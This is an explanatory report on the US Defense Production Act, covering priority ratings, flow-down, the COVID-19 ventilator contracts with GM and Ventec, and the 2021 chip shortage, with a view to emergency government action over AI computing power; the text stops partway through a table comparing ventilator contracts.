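# The Defense Production Act in the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2021 chip shortage, and what its record suggests for emergency action over computing power

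## The law and the two shortages

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defense. The president can put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, allocate scarce goods, pay firms to add production capacity, and require firms to provide business information. For most of its history, the act has been used mainly for military procurement. In 2020 and 2021, the Trump and Biden administrations used it to obtain ventilators, masks and vaccine inputs during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, the Biden administration also threatened to use it to get supply data from semiconductor firms during a worldwide chip shortage.

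Both episodes offer some evidence on the newer question of what the US government could do, and how quickly, if it wanted to direct compute in an emergency or learn who holds it. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, mostly specialized chips in data centers.

### From the Korean War to emergency preparedness

The act became law on September 8, 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro 2023) traces it to the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The second of these let the president give military contracts priority over deliveries to private buyers or for export, and require firms to accept those contracts. Much of this authority lapsed after 1945, so President Truman had to ask Congress for it again. The 1950 act was meant to speed up mobilization for the Korean War, according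 to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a US Army War College history.

The original act had seven titles and reached much further into the economy than the present one, but Congress let four titles lapse in 1953. Title II had allowed the president to requisition materials and property. Title IV covered wage and price controls, Title V the settlement of labor disputes, and Title VI consumer and real estate credit. The loss of Title II matters most here, because the president can no longer use the act to requisition a factory, a warehouse of masks or a data center. The remaining titles work through orders, money and demands for information. The House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee still oversee the act, a legacy of the lapsed economic controls.

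As the list of powers shrank, Congress widened the purposes that could justify them. Every major power in the act depends on a link to "national defense", which in 1950 meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, the main additions were emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and help to foreign countries with their critical infrastructure in 2009. The 1994 change took its definition of emergency preparedness from the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law. That definition includes anything done to prepare for a hazard or to reduce its effects on civilians. On that reading, the Defense Production Act covers a pandemic even though no enemy is involved.

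### The powers still in force

Title I lets an agency place priority-rated orders. A supplier must generally accept a rated order and must fill it before unrated orders when it cannot meet every delivery date. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers, a process called flow-down, so that the parts and materials for the order also get priority. Title I also permits allocation orders, which reserve, divert or limit the use of materials, services or facilities.

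Priority ratings were routine long before the pandemic. The Defense Department has reported that it includes one in virtually all of its eligible contracts for industrial goods. Civilian agencies used them less, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months after the hurricanes of 2017, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, Levin's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee. By contrast, a June 2019 Homeland Security report, which Neenan and Nicastro cite, recorded no allocation action since the end of the Cold War. The allocation power mostly served as backing for arrangements such as the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines make aircraft available to the military for a crisis and get preference in carrying its peacetime traffic.

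Title I does not cover employment contracts, and it cannot be used to impose wage or price controls unless Congress passes a joint resolution. Section 101(b) also requires the president to make two findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The test is demanding as written, but the president decides whether the facts meet it.

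Title III lets the government fund added production capacity through purchases, purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. A purchase commitment assures a manufacturer of a buyer before it spends money on a new line, which reduces its risk of losing demand once the emergency ends. For purchases and purchase commitments, the president must ordinarily determine that industry would not provide the needed capacity in time on its own, and Congress must authorize actions above $50 million. The president can waive these requirements during a declared national emergency, but Congress must still appropriate the money.

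Title VII contains the act's general provisions. Its industrial survey power, in section 705, lets the president require firms to answer questions about their business "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", with penalties for refusal. The president has delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce. Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements, in which competing firms coordinate with the government and receive limited protection from antitrust law. Without that protection, rival suppliers who met to divide up deliveries of masks could face an antitrust suit.

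The remaining provision, section 707, protects firms from lawsuits over what they do to comply with the act. If a manufacturer delivers late to a hospital chain because it had to fill a rated order first, it has a defense against the chain's claim, even if a court later finds the rated order invalid. But Neenan and Nicastro note that section 707 does not give firms general immunity from claims by third parties injured by a product, and that the government does not automatically cover a contractor's costs in such cases.

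Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in 2012, delegates the president's Title I powers to six cabinet secretaries, divided by subject. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is responsible for health resources, and the Department of Commerce for industrial goods in general, including semiconductors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2008 that some agencies had no system or regulations for priorities and allocations. They have since built them, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), but HHS still entered the pandemic with little experience using the act.

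Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done more than 50 times. After a lapse in late 2025 and several short renewals, the latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), runs only to December 11, 2026. Four provisions do not expire, including the protection from lawsuits and the section on voluntary agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Priority ratings, production funding and the survey power are not among the four, so if the act lapsed, the government would lose its means of compelling firms, but firms would keep their legal protection.

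### The medical shortage of March 2020

HHS runs the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve for medical emergencies. GAO reports that within a month of the start of the pandemic, HHS had distributed most of the stockpile's protective equipment to states and other recipients. Meanwhile, states, tribes and local governments were asking FEMA for millions of gloves and N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter at least 95 percent of airborne particles), far more than domestic manufacturers could supply.

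Imports could not easily fill the gap. The United States depended on foreign makers for some basic items, such as surgical gowns and nitrile gloves, and other countries wanted them at the same time. Alkire, president of Premier, a company that buys supplies for hospitals, wrote in *Statement on Executive Order Prioritizing Health and Medical Resources for COVID-19* that even the largest health systems, which had once held 12 months of protective equipment, were down to less than four weeks of supply. Alkire had a strong reason to press the government for action, but the figure fits GAO's account. It also helps explain why a stockpile that looks ample in normal times can fail, since months of ordinary supply run out quickly when use multiplies.

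President Trump declared a national emergency on March 13 and signed three executive orders over ten days later that month. The White House's *Executive Order 13909* (2020), of March 18, found that protective equipment and ventilators met the test in section 101(b) and gave the Secretary of HHS the priority and allocation powers over health and medical resources. The secretary could add other items to the list. Executive Order 13910, of March 23, addressed hoarding and price gouging, which were a concern for both disinfectants and protective equipment. Executive Order 13911, of March 27, let the Secretaries of HHS and Homeland Security use Title III to expand production of goods such as ventilators, and delegated more powers under Titles I and VII.

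These orders only delegated the president's authority to departments, which still had to decide what they needed, find a firm that could make it and sign a contract. On March 25, a week after the first order, the Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that the administration had yet to give industry any public direction under it. Any estimate of how quickly the act worked therefore depends on whether it starts from the president's announcement or from the first rated contract.

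Use of the act then grew quickly. By September 2021, GAO counted 73 priority-rated contracts and orders, 60 projects and other actions to expand domestic production (some outside Title III), and one overarching voluntary agreement. Agencies told GAO that nobody had used the act on this scale for medical goods before.

### The chip shortage of 2021

The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* lists several causes of the semiconductor shortage that began in 2020, some of them older than the pandemic. Makers of older types of chip were already struggling to get production equipment, and electronics assemblers were short of simple components such as capacitors. Demand was also rising because electric vehicles and 5G networks need more chips than the products they replace. The pandemic then raised demand for all kinds of electronics, while factory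 fires, winter storms, energy shortages and COVID-19 closures reduced supply.

A request for information (RFI) is a published notice in which the government asks firms for data or comments, normally without compulsion. Commerce issued one about the chip shortage in September 2021 and received more than 150 responses, from nearly every major chip producer and from many chip buyers. Median demand for the chips that buyers singled out was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The median buyer's inventory of the products that were hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. These figures cover only the chips that buyers chose to complain about, so they show the shortage at its worst rather than across the whole market.

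Because inventories were thin, a closure of two or three weeks at an overseas chip plant could stop an American factory that held only three to five days of stock. Carmakers did shut down production and furlough workers.

Chip producers had little spare capacity. Their fabrication plants, or fabs, ran at over 90 percent of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for a process that needs regular maintenance. The Commerce Department identified the lack of fab capacity to process silicon wafers into chips as the main bottleneck. An industry forecast put capital spending in 2021 at close to $150 billion, when it had never before exceeded $115 billion in a year. But new fabs take years to build, and even the investments firms had announced earlier would not begin to add output until the second half of 2022.

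The chip shortage was worst for old designs: microcontrollers for cars and medical devices, analog chips that manage power, and optoelectronic chips for sensors. The processors in AI data centers are made on much newer production lines.

### Why the same law did different work

A priority rating moves one buyer ahead of others in the queue but does not create goods. How much it helps depends on whether producers can then increase output.

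Production of medical goods could often expand, because more factories could learn to make ventilators and masks if they had parts, designs and money. In April 2020 HHS signed a rated contract worth $489.4 million with General Motors, a carmaker, for 30,000 ventilators. A rating on such a contract helps the new producer get components, and production funding can pay for additional production lines.

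A carmaker cannot turn an assembly plant into a fab. Fabs were already close to full in 2021, so a rated order for chips would mostly have moved them from one customer to another. Those who lost chips might have included makers of medical devices, who used some of the same scarce chips as the car industry. Production funding could have helped in the long run but would not have restarted an idle car plant that year. Information was what the government could hope to improve quickly. Producers did not always have a clear view of demand, and many buyers did not know where their chips came from, which is why Commerce asked for data and why the survey power was discussed.

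The difference between the two shortages is one of degree. American factories could not replace foreign gloves and gowns overnight, and chipmakers did raise output somewhat by running existing plants harder. Computing power shares features with both cases. New data centers and chips take time to build, as chip factories do, but much existing capacity can switch from one user's work to another's without new construction.

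The relevant questions are therefore how quickly each power produced goods or data, how far companies cooperated and whether they would have done the same without the law behind the request, and how much of that experience would carry over to compute.

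## How a priority order moves through a supply chain

A priority rating is a short code that a government buyer adds to an ordinary purchase contract. Agency regulations, rather than the act itself, set most of the supplier's duties. The Department of Commerce's rules for industrial goods are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). HHS's rules for medical goods are in the code's online edition, the eCFR, under *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024). The two sets of rules closely match because Congress told the agencies to develop a unified system. HHS issued its current version after the pandemic, but the Commerce rules described here were in force in 2020.

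### Who may place a rating

Cabinet secretaries exercise the president's power to rate orders for the goods their departments oversee, but only for programs that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has approved in writing. In most civilian emergencies, Homeland Security gives the approval. The Strategic National Stockpile is one of the approved health programs. Each program has a symbol that forms part of the rating.

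The other part of the rating shows its level, DO or DX. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over unrated orders. Orders at the same level have equal priority. According to *HHS DPA Title 1 Authority*, a guide from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), the Secretary of HHS has delegated DO ratings to that office but kept the authority to approve DX ratings. HHS can also issue a directive, which requires a firm to take or stop a particular action and normally overrides a DX order.

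When the pandemic began, FEMA had no priority rules of its own and relied on Commerce's under delegated authority. It published its rules, the *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System (EMPAS)*, on May 13, 2020, eight weeks after the president gave HHS its pandemic powers.

### What the order must state and how a firm may answer

A rated order must include the rating, a required delivery date, the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the supplier must follow the priority regulations. The words "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as a delivery date, because the supplier compares dates to decide which orders to move.

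The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In an emergency, the buyer can set a shorter deadline by adding a statement to the order. Commerce's rules allow a deadline as short as six hours if the emergency has already occurred, or 12 hours if the order is to prepare for an imminent hazard (*Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations*, Federal Register, 2014). The six-hour minimum applied during the first year of the pandemic (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). HHS's 2024 rules have the same two minimums, but according to those rules, emergency orders usually allow about two working days.

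These deadlines cover only the supplier's answer. A firm can accept an order within six hours and still need months to make the goods.

A firm must accept a rated order unless the regulations allow or require it to refuse. If it cannot meet the requested delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It cannot refuse because of commitments to unrated customers, since the purpose of the rating is to displace them. It must, however, refuse a DO order that would delay any rated order it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay a previously accepted DX order, and in either case offer a later date.

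The regulations also let a firm refuse in these cases:

- The buyer will not meet the firm's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The firm does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The firm makes the item only for its own use and has filled no outside orders for it in two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item itself.
- Acceptance would violate another order or regulation under the act.

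If a firm makes an item mainly for its own use but sold some of it in the two years before the order, it must accept rated orders up to the amount or the share of production it sold in that period, whichever is greater.

The supplier may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, but it does not have to charge less. HHS's 2015 interim rule, which set out its first priority rules, explained that a firm need not fill a rated order at a price out of line with similar sales. A rating therefore moves the government up the queue at roughly the ordinary price, which can be very valuable in a shortage.

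A firm that thinks a requirement causes it exceptional hardship can ask HHS for an exception and appeal a refusal. It must keep complying in the meantime unless HHS grants relief in writing.

### What happens to the other customers

In this invented example, a manufacturer makes 1,000 units a week, has no stock, and owes 4,000 units to existing customers. It then receives a DO order for 2,000 units, due in two weeks.

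| Week | Who receives the 1,000 units if the order has no rating | Who receives them if the order has a DO rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing customers | Government |
| 2 | Existing customers | Government |
| 3 | Existing customers | Existing customers |
| 4 | Existing customers | Existing customers |
| 5 | Government | Existing customers |
| 6 | Government | Existing customers |

The factory makes 6,000 units in six weeks with or without the priority rating. With the rating, the government gets all its units in two weeks instead of six, and every other customer waits two weeks longer.

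The gains and losses in waiting time also cancel out. The government's 2,000 units each arrive four weeks sooner, a gain of 8,000 unit-weeks, while the other customers' 4,000 units each arrive two weeks later, a loss of 8,000 unit-weeks. The rating helps overall only if the government needs the units more urgently than the customers who wait. That is plausible when a federal stockpile sends ventilators to the worst-hit hospitals, but less so when the customers who wait are hospitals that are hit just as hard.

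The delivery date matters as much as the rating, because the regulations require a firm to change its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet a rated order's delivery date. If the government had asked for delivery in six weeks, the manufacturer could have served its existing customers first, and the rating would have changed nothing. The regulations also forbid buyers to use a rating to get goods earlier than they need them.

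Now suppose a DX order for 1,000 units, due in one week, arrives on the same day as the DO order. The DX order takes the first week's output and pushes the DO order into weeks two and three. Half of the DO order would miss its original date, so the manufacturer would have to offer a later date for that half. The unrated customers would wait three extra weeks instead of two.

In its 2015 analysis, HHS similarly expected ratings mostly to change when firms completed their orders, not necessarily to reduce the total volume. It therefore estimated that a firm's gains and losses from swapping one order for another would roughly offset each other. This estimate covered the firm filling the order but not the losses to customers whose orders were delayed.

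### Passing the rating to suppliers

The example assumes that the manufacturer has enough parts. In a real shortage it may not, and flow-down is meant to deal with this. Every firm in the chain must pass the rating on to its suppliers when it buys what it needs to fill the order, including parts, packaging, services and the supplies that keep machines running. A firm may leave the rating off small purchases if it can get them on time without one.

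If the parts will not arrive in time, the firm must use parts from its inventory. It then has 90 days to order replacements with a DO rating, even if the original order was DX. These rules stop a firm from holding back stock for other customers and give it some assurance that it can replace what it uses.

A firm cannot use a rating to get production machinery or expand its plant without separate authority, which for machinery it requests from the Department of Commerce. A rating on a mask contract therefore helps the maker get fabric for its existing lines, but does not by itself give it priority for a new machine. HHS can authorize a firm to place rated orders before the government has signed the main contract, which may save time on parts that take long to make. If the contract never follows, the government owes the firm nothing for canceled orders.

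Flow-down also works less well as more firms hold ratings. GAO reports that early in the pandemic, more than 10 companies with rated contracts were trying at the same time to get meltblown fabric, a filter material used in N95 respirators and ventilators. When orders have equal ratings, the supplier must fill them in order of required delivery date, and then by date of receipt if the delivery dates match. This rule does not increase the supply of fabric, so HHS officials had to help the companies find other suppliers and other ways to make it.

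In spring 2020, HHS and other agencies began meeting to discuss these effects before they placed more ratings. They considered, for example, whether rated orders of liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave too little for water treatment plants and space launch sites. HHS also wrote a template to help its staff estimate how a proposed rating would affect a firm's other contracts and suppliers.

Firms that had ratings mostly found them useful. A company that needed meltblown fabric told GAO that it placed rated orders with its supplier to be sure of meeting its delivery date, and vaccine manufacturers said that ratings kept their supplies steady. GAO spoke with six companies that had rated contracts or federal money for expansion and got written answers from six vaccine manufacturers, but it warned that this sample does not represent industry as a whole. The sample also included only firms that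 the government was helping and left out the customers who had to wait because of rated orders, although one vaccine manufacturer warned that ratings could constrain supplies for other medicines.

The chain depends on each firm knowing what to do with the code. William Russell, a GAO director, told a House subcommittee that government program offices and companies with rated orders from the Defense Department or HHS sometimes misunderstood their duty to pass the rating on (Russell 2025, *Defense Production Act*). This can cause delays, because a supplier that receives an unrated order has no reason to move it ahead of others, even if the part will go into a rated product. Both departments responded by training their contracting staff and contacting companies.

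The Defense Department puts ratings on nearly all its industrial contracts, so Russell's finding covers people experienced with ratings as well as beginners. An agency that extended ratings to an industry with little defense business should probably expect more of these mistakes.

### Lawsuits and penalties

Section 707 protects a firm from liability when filling a rated order delays its other customers' orders, so those customers bear the loss. The priority rules provide no government compensation for them.

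When most of the act lapsed on September 30, 2025, firms still had to perform contracts that were already rated, but agencies could no longer sign new rated contracts or rate existing ones. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an analysis by the law firm Haynes Boone, considered it arguable that agencies could still place new orders under umbrella contracts rated before the lapse. An agency with such contracts in place would be less exposed to another lapse than one that waited for an emergency to sign them.

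Willful violation of the rules is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny next to a contract such as the $489.4 million ventilator deal with General Motors, so a large firm has more reason to fear prosecution of its managers or a court injunction ordering it to comply. If HHS concludes that a firm broke the rules by mistake, it can tell the firm what to correct, and may treat a failure to do so as willful. Firms must keep records of rated transactions for at least three years, and HHS can inspect them.

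A firm that cannot find a part or reconcile two rated orders can ask HHS for "special priorities assistance". HHS may then find another supplier or help settle the conflict. This is probably more useful than a penalty when the supplier is willing but short of materials.

### When the government wants to control the whole market

Section 101(b) requires two presidential findings, on scarcity and on civilian hardship, only when the government wants to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A single rated order does not require them. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the limit on civilian controls reflects a 1953 decision, as the Korean War ended, to keep the powers for defense production but mostly withdraw them from the civilian market.

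Section 101 does not define when a large number of rated orders becomes control of the general market. This mattered little in practice in March 2020, because President Trump made the findings for medical resources in the same order that gave HHS its powers.

HHS's rules also require it to write a plan before it uses its allocation power. The plan must list the goods and suppliers affected, explain how much each order will reserve or divert and for how long, and evaluate the effect on civilian buyers. HHS may allocate goods only if priority ratings cannot secure enough supply or would themselves cause severe and prolonged disruption. The government issued only one allocation order during the pandemic, to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country.

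### The approval chain in 2020

During the pandemic, an agency needed approval before it could place a priority rating on a contract. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) describes a review by three bodies, which the government set up between January and April 2020. The Joint DPA Office and the Unified Coordination Group, both led by FEMA and HHS together, reviewed agencies' requests, and the White House Coronavirus Task Force made the final decision.

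Agencies could also use an expedited process, which gave the task force one hour to review a request. If nobody objected in that time, the request was approved. For ventilators, the White House bypassed the normal review and gave approval directly by presidential memorandum.

According to a FEMA official, the task force considered whether a manufacturer could serve all its customers, what relationships it already had with health care providers, and whether states were also buying from it. Without these checks, a federal order might have taken masks from a state that had found its own supplier. Officials told GAO that the task force favored limited use of the act so that it could equip hospitals while disrupting private industry as little as possible.

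On paper, with a one-hour review and a six-hour deadline, an agency could have both its approval and the supplier's answer on the same day. But the expedited route did not shorten the work of choosing a supplier and agreeing on a contract.

### How ready the agencies were

HHS had made little use of ratings before 2015, applying them to vaccination supplies during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. GAO found that three of 20 HHS contracting officers had experience with the priority powers, and that HHS had offered no formal training in them before COVID-19. In 2008, GAO had recommended that civilian agencies consider rating contracts in advance for goods they would probably need in an emergency. HHS had not done so, saying it could get what it needed on the commercial market.

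FEMA had used ratings hundreds of times after the 2017 hurricanes, but the office responsible for the act had only four full-time employees, according to FEMA's review of its pandemic response, which GAO cites. Another 26 people from FEMA, HHS and the Defense Department joined them during the response, but only some knew the act and many needed training first. In the review, FEMA called the lack of trained, permanent supply chain staff a major operational gap. By October 2021, it had identified 10 employees who could reinforce the office in a future emergency.

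The agencies had some warning. In 2019 HHS ran a series of exercises about a new virus spreading quickly around the world, ending in August with one called Crimson Contagion. HHS, FEMA, the Defense Department and the White House took part. HHS reported that participants in that exercise were unclear about whether and how they could use the act to relieve medical shortages. It recommended that agencies study how production funding and voluntary agreements could help in a pandemic, and that officials be briefed on the act. In June 2020, HHS officials told GAO that they had not acted on these recommendations before the pandemic began.

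It is hard to say how much faster a prepared HHS would have been. Briefing officials beforehand would not have increased the supply of masks, and the department placed its first ratings within weeks. Inexperience probably slowed the stages before an order went out, when officials had to set up new offices and learn the rules while trying to buy goods. HHS created an office for the act in June 2020, after the most acute phase of the ventilator shortage had passed.

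According to Russell, agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, nearly all for military goods. The total is approximate because the Defense Department estimated its share from the number of contracts it signed. Even so, it shows that the priority system works routinely at the Defense Department, and that much of what HHS lacked in 2020 was experience the Defense Department already had.

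### What the agencies rated and how they kept track

The pandemic ratings were few by comparison but often covered very large contracts. GAO sorted the 73 that agencies placed through September 2021 as follows.

| Type of goods | Mar.–June 2020 | July–Sept. 2020 | Oct.–Dec. 2020 | Jan.–Mar. 2021 | Apr.–June 2021 | July–Sept. 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical supplies, such as ventilators and respirators | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
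| Vaccine supplies, such as syringes and vials | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Vaccines and therapeutics | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Diagnostics | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 73 |

In 2020, agencies placed 58 of the 73 ratings in the table. They began with goods for treating patients and protecting staff, and by autumn had moved on to vaccines, treatments and tests. The table counts only the government's own ratings. Each could lead to many rated orders between firms, so the number of suppliers affected was far higher than 73.

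A count of contracts is also a poor measure of what firms delivered. In its 2020 audit, GAO identified 25 rated contracts for medical supplies, initially worth about $3.3 billion. HHS had placed 19 of them and FEMA six. This set differs from the 25 in the first row of the table because it includes three syringe contracts that GAO later counted as vaccine supplies. HHS told GAO that firms had delivered most of the ventilators, but HHS had not provided detailed delivery data for the ventilators or for its respirators.

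Nobody could have identified the rated contracts by searching the federal procurement database. It had no field for a priority rating, and by then it held more than 72,000 contract actions related to COVID-19. Only four of the 25 contracts mentioned a rating. All four were FEMA orders for N95 respirators, and the contracting officers had added the note on their own initiative. GAO compiled its list from agency announcements and then asked the agencies for the contracts.

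The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets reporting rules for agencies, had told them to mark pandemic purchases in the database but had not asked them to identify ratings. OMB introduced a label for contracts that reimbursed firms for paid leave, so it could have introduced a similar one for ratings. GAO warned that without such a label, neither agencies nor Congress could properly assess whether the act was working. In July 2021, 16 months after the first executive order, OMB's procurement office set up a central page where agencies could record their past and future pandemic ratings.

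## Ventilators: rated contracts and converted car plants

Ventilators accounted for most of the money in the early rated contracts for medical supplies. GAO lists nine ventilator contracts, for 180,906 machines, initially worth $2.34 billion of the $3.3 billion total. In two of the nine, a ventilator maker partnered with a carmaker that had idle capacity. One of these pairs, Ventec Life Systems and General Motors (GM), offers the best evidence on what compulsion adds, because the president ordered GM to do what it said it was already doing.

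### From the first call to the last delivery

Ventec, a small company near Seattle, made 200 to 250 ventilators a month in early 2020. HeraldNet reported that its chief executive, Chris Kiple, had wanted a partner to help it expand since early March. A coalition of chief executives called stopthespread.org introduced the company to GM. GM's timeline, reprinted in Hudson Valley Press' *First GM V+Pro Ventilators Are Ready For Delivery* (2020), dates the first conference calls to March 17 and 18, though Kiple dated the first call to March 19.

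GM began contacting its suppliers on March 20 and within 72 hours had a plan for obtaining every part. This sourcing was probably GM's main contribution. A Ventec ventilator has about 700 components, and some of Ventec's usual suppliers could not make enough of them. GM could turn to companies that already made car parts in large numbers. One of them, Twin City Die Castings of Minneapolis, took on a small piston for the ventilator's compressor, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers article *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators*.

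GM first planned only to help Ventec make more ventilators in Ventec's own factory. President Trump told reporters on March 21 that carmakers were making ventilators "right now", but GM was still studying whether it could build them, as FactCheck.org pointed out in *Trump's Premature Claim about Ventilator Production* (2020). On March 25 crews began preparing a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Two days later the companies announced that GM would build ventilators there and might ship the first in April.

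The president signed his order hours after GM said it would go ahead, according to Law360's *Trump Wields Wartime Law For GM To Make Ventilators* (2020). The White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding General Motors Company* directed the Secretary of HHS to use "any and all authority" under the act to make GM accept and prioritize ventilator contracts. It left the number of ventilators to the secretary and set no price or delivery date.

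Those terms came on April 8, when HHS awarded GM its $489.4 million contract. GM had to deliver 6,132 ventilators by June 1 and all 30,000 by the end of August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act (DPA) and the COVID-19 Pandemic*. GM delivered its first ten machines by mid-April, and the first shipments went to two hospitals in the Chicago area.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days from the president's order | Days from the contract |
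|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 | First call between GM and Ventec | 10 before | 22 before |
| March 20 | GM starts sourcing parts | 7 before | 19 before |
| March 25 | Crews start preparing the Kokomo plant | 2 before | 14 before |
| March 27 | President's order | 0 | 12 before |
| April 8 | HHS contract | 12 after | 0 |
| April 18 | Third shipment arrives near Chicago | 22 after | 10 after |
| August 31 | Companies announce completion | 157 after | 145 after |

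The companies' own figure was 154 days, which Today's Medical Developments' *GM completes federal ventilator order* repeats without a start date. Counting back 154 days from August 31 gives March 30. If the count ended when the last machines shipped the weekend before, it began on March 28 or 29. The companies therefore seem to have counted from just after the president's order, rather than from their first call or the contract. Their claim of one ventilator about every seven minutes is roughly the same period divided by 30,000, so it is an average over the whole project rather than the speed of the finished production line.

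GAO instead dates the GM award to May 4 and values it at $476.1 million, but warns that it could not verify every award date. The HHS inspector general's *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements* later found inaccurate data in the federal procurement database for four of the five ventilator contracts audited. May 4 may be the date of a revised contract. April 8 is the better starting point because HHS announced the award that day and GM was delivering ventilators before the end of April.

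Production grew quickly for a plant that had never made a medical device, but more slowly than GM had hoped. In late March the company expected to build 10,000 ventilators a month from mid-April, which would have completed the order by mid-July. When the first machines were ready, it planned to ship just over 600 in April and almost half the order by the end of June, according to a company release published by MCADCafe, *First General Motors-Ventec Critical Care V+Pro Ventilators Ready for Delivery*.

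### Whether the order mattered

President Trump said "GM was wasting time" in his *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production* (2020), though he also called the negotiations productive there. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, said GM had "dragged its heels for days" before committing to the investment, according to Krisher's Associated Press report, *How GM's ventilator plan went from Trump praise to doghouse within days* (2020). GM and Ventec answered that the order changed nothing because they were already working as fast as they could. Kaitlin Wowak, who studies industrial supply chains at the University of Notre Dame, called their pace "lightning-fast".

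The dates support the companies on the main point. They had found each other, planned the parts supply and started work on the plant before the president signed anything. Their first call came a day before the executive order that gave HHS its priority powers. Michigan Public (2020) reports that other manufacturers also ordered parts and began retooling before FEMA placed orders.

Navarro's complaint was narrower and may have had some merit. GM had not committed to building ventilators itself by March 21, and it announced the Kokomo plan only on the day of the order. But the government had not committed to a purchase either, even as it pressed GM to hurry. From March 22, FEMA repeatedly asked Ventec how many machines it could build at various prices, without settling on a number. *Trump issues order in effort to force General Motors to produce ventilators* (Krisher, 2020) reports that a Ventec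 executive warned this could slow the expansion. The plan then was to build as many as 80,000 ventilators for about $1 billion, with several hundred million dollars paid up front, and FEMA was considering whether that was too expensive.

The threat may therefore have had more effect on the government than on GM. Two days after the order, officials began to settle the quantity with the companies, and HHS signed ten days after that. Yet Philips, a Dutch medical equipment company, got its ventilator contract about as quickly without being singled out. It made its first offer on March 24, received formal permission to proceed on March 30 and had a contract on April 7. The president did not issue an order naming Philips and five other manufacturers until April 2, after HHS had told the company to go ahead.

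There is also little sign that the threat won better terms. On the day of the order, Trump complained that GM was offering only 6,000 ventilators in late April, after promising 40,000. Ventec replied that it had changed its numbers only because agencies had asked for a range of quantities and prices. The final contract required 6,132 machines by June 1, about a month later than the offer Trump had attacked. The average price was about $16,300, compared with $12,500 under the larger plan and the $18,000 that Ventec's machines generally sold for. These prices are hard to compare because the larger plan spread the cost of retooling over more units and the final contract was for a simpler model.

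It is also doubtful that the order could have legally compelled GM to make ventilators if the company had been unwilling. GM could have refused a rated order on the ground that it had never supplied them. HHS could have argued that GM had just announced it would make them, but that argument depended on GM having volunteered.

The contract money probably had a larger effect than the threat, mainly on how many ventilators the companies built. They started with their own funds, and Domonoske reported in *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* that GM had indicated it would mass-produce ventilators with or without a mandate. Manufacturers worldwide had more orders than they could fill, so some production would very likely have gone ahead anyway. But Kiple said Ventec needed government money to pay parts suppliers and expand its factory. By early summer, doctors were using ventilators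 less, so a commercial venture would have had good reason to stop well short of 30,000. The contract kept a buyer in place until the end of August.

The best evidence that the rating helped comes from a supplier, Velentium, rather than from GM or Ventec. The Houston engineering firm built the 141 systems used to test the ventilators and had five weeks to supply them. Its chief executive, Dan Purvis, called the act an invaluable logistics tool in an interview carried by Supply Chain Dive. He said his team never waited in any line, because it could show a letter citing the president's authority and have orders, shipments and flights moved forward.

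This benefit is specific and fits how flow-down should work, though Purvis did not estimate how much time it saved. Part of the effect may have come from the president's name. The test systems may have counted as production equipment, which needs separate authority, but probably few suppliers who received such a letter considered the distinction. The letter also could not supply missing parts, so when components ran short, the companies redesigned the product, reducing Ventec's five-in-one machine to a ventilator alone.

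### Rated and unrated contracts compared

The other carmaker contract went to General Electric, which worked with Ford. The $336 million contract was for 50,000 simpler ventilators, to be built at a Ford components plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, by July 13. As with GM, the companies announced their plan before they could confirm a government contract.

HHS also contracted with established manufacturers that did not use a carmaker's factory. The table compares five large contracts, using figures from the companies, MedTech Dive and ASME. The prices are averages that sometimes include accessories, and the machines differ in what they can do.

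| Contractor | Rated? | Ventilators ordered | Average price | Original deadline | Ventilators delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric with Ford | Yes | 50,000 | $6,700 | July 13 | 50,000 |
| Philips | Yes | 43,000 | $15,000 | End of December | 12,300 |
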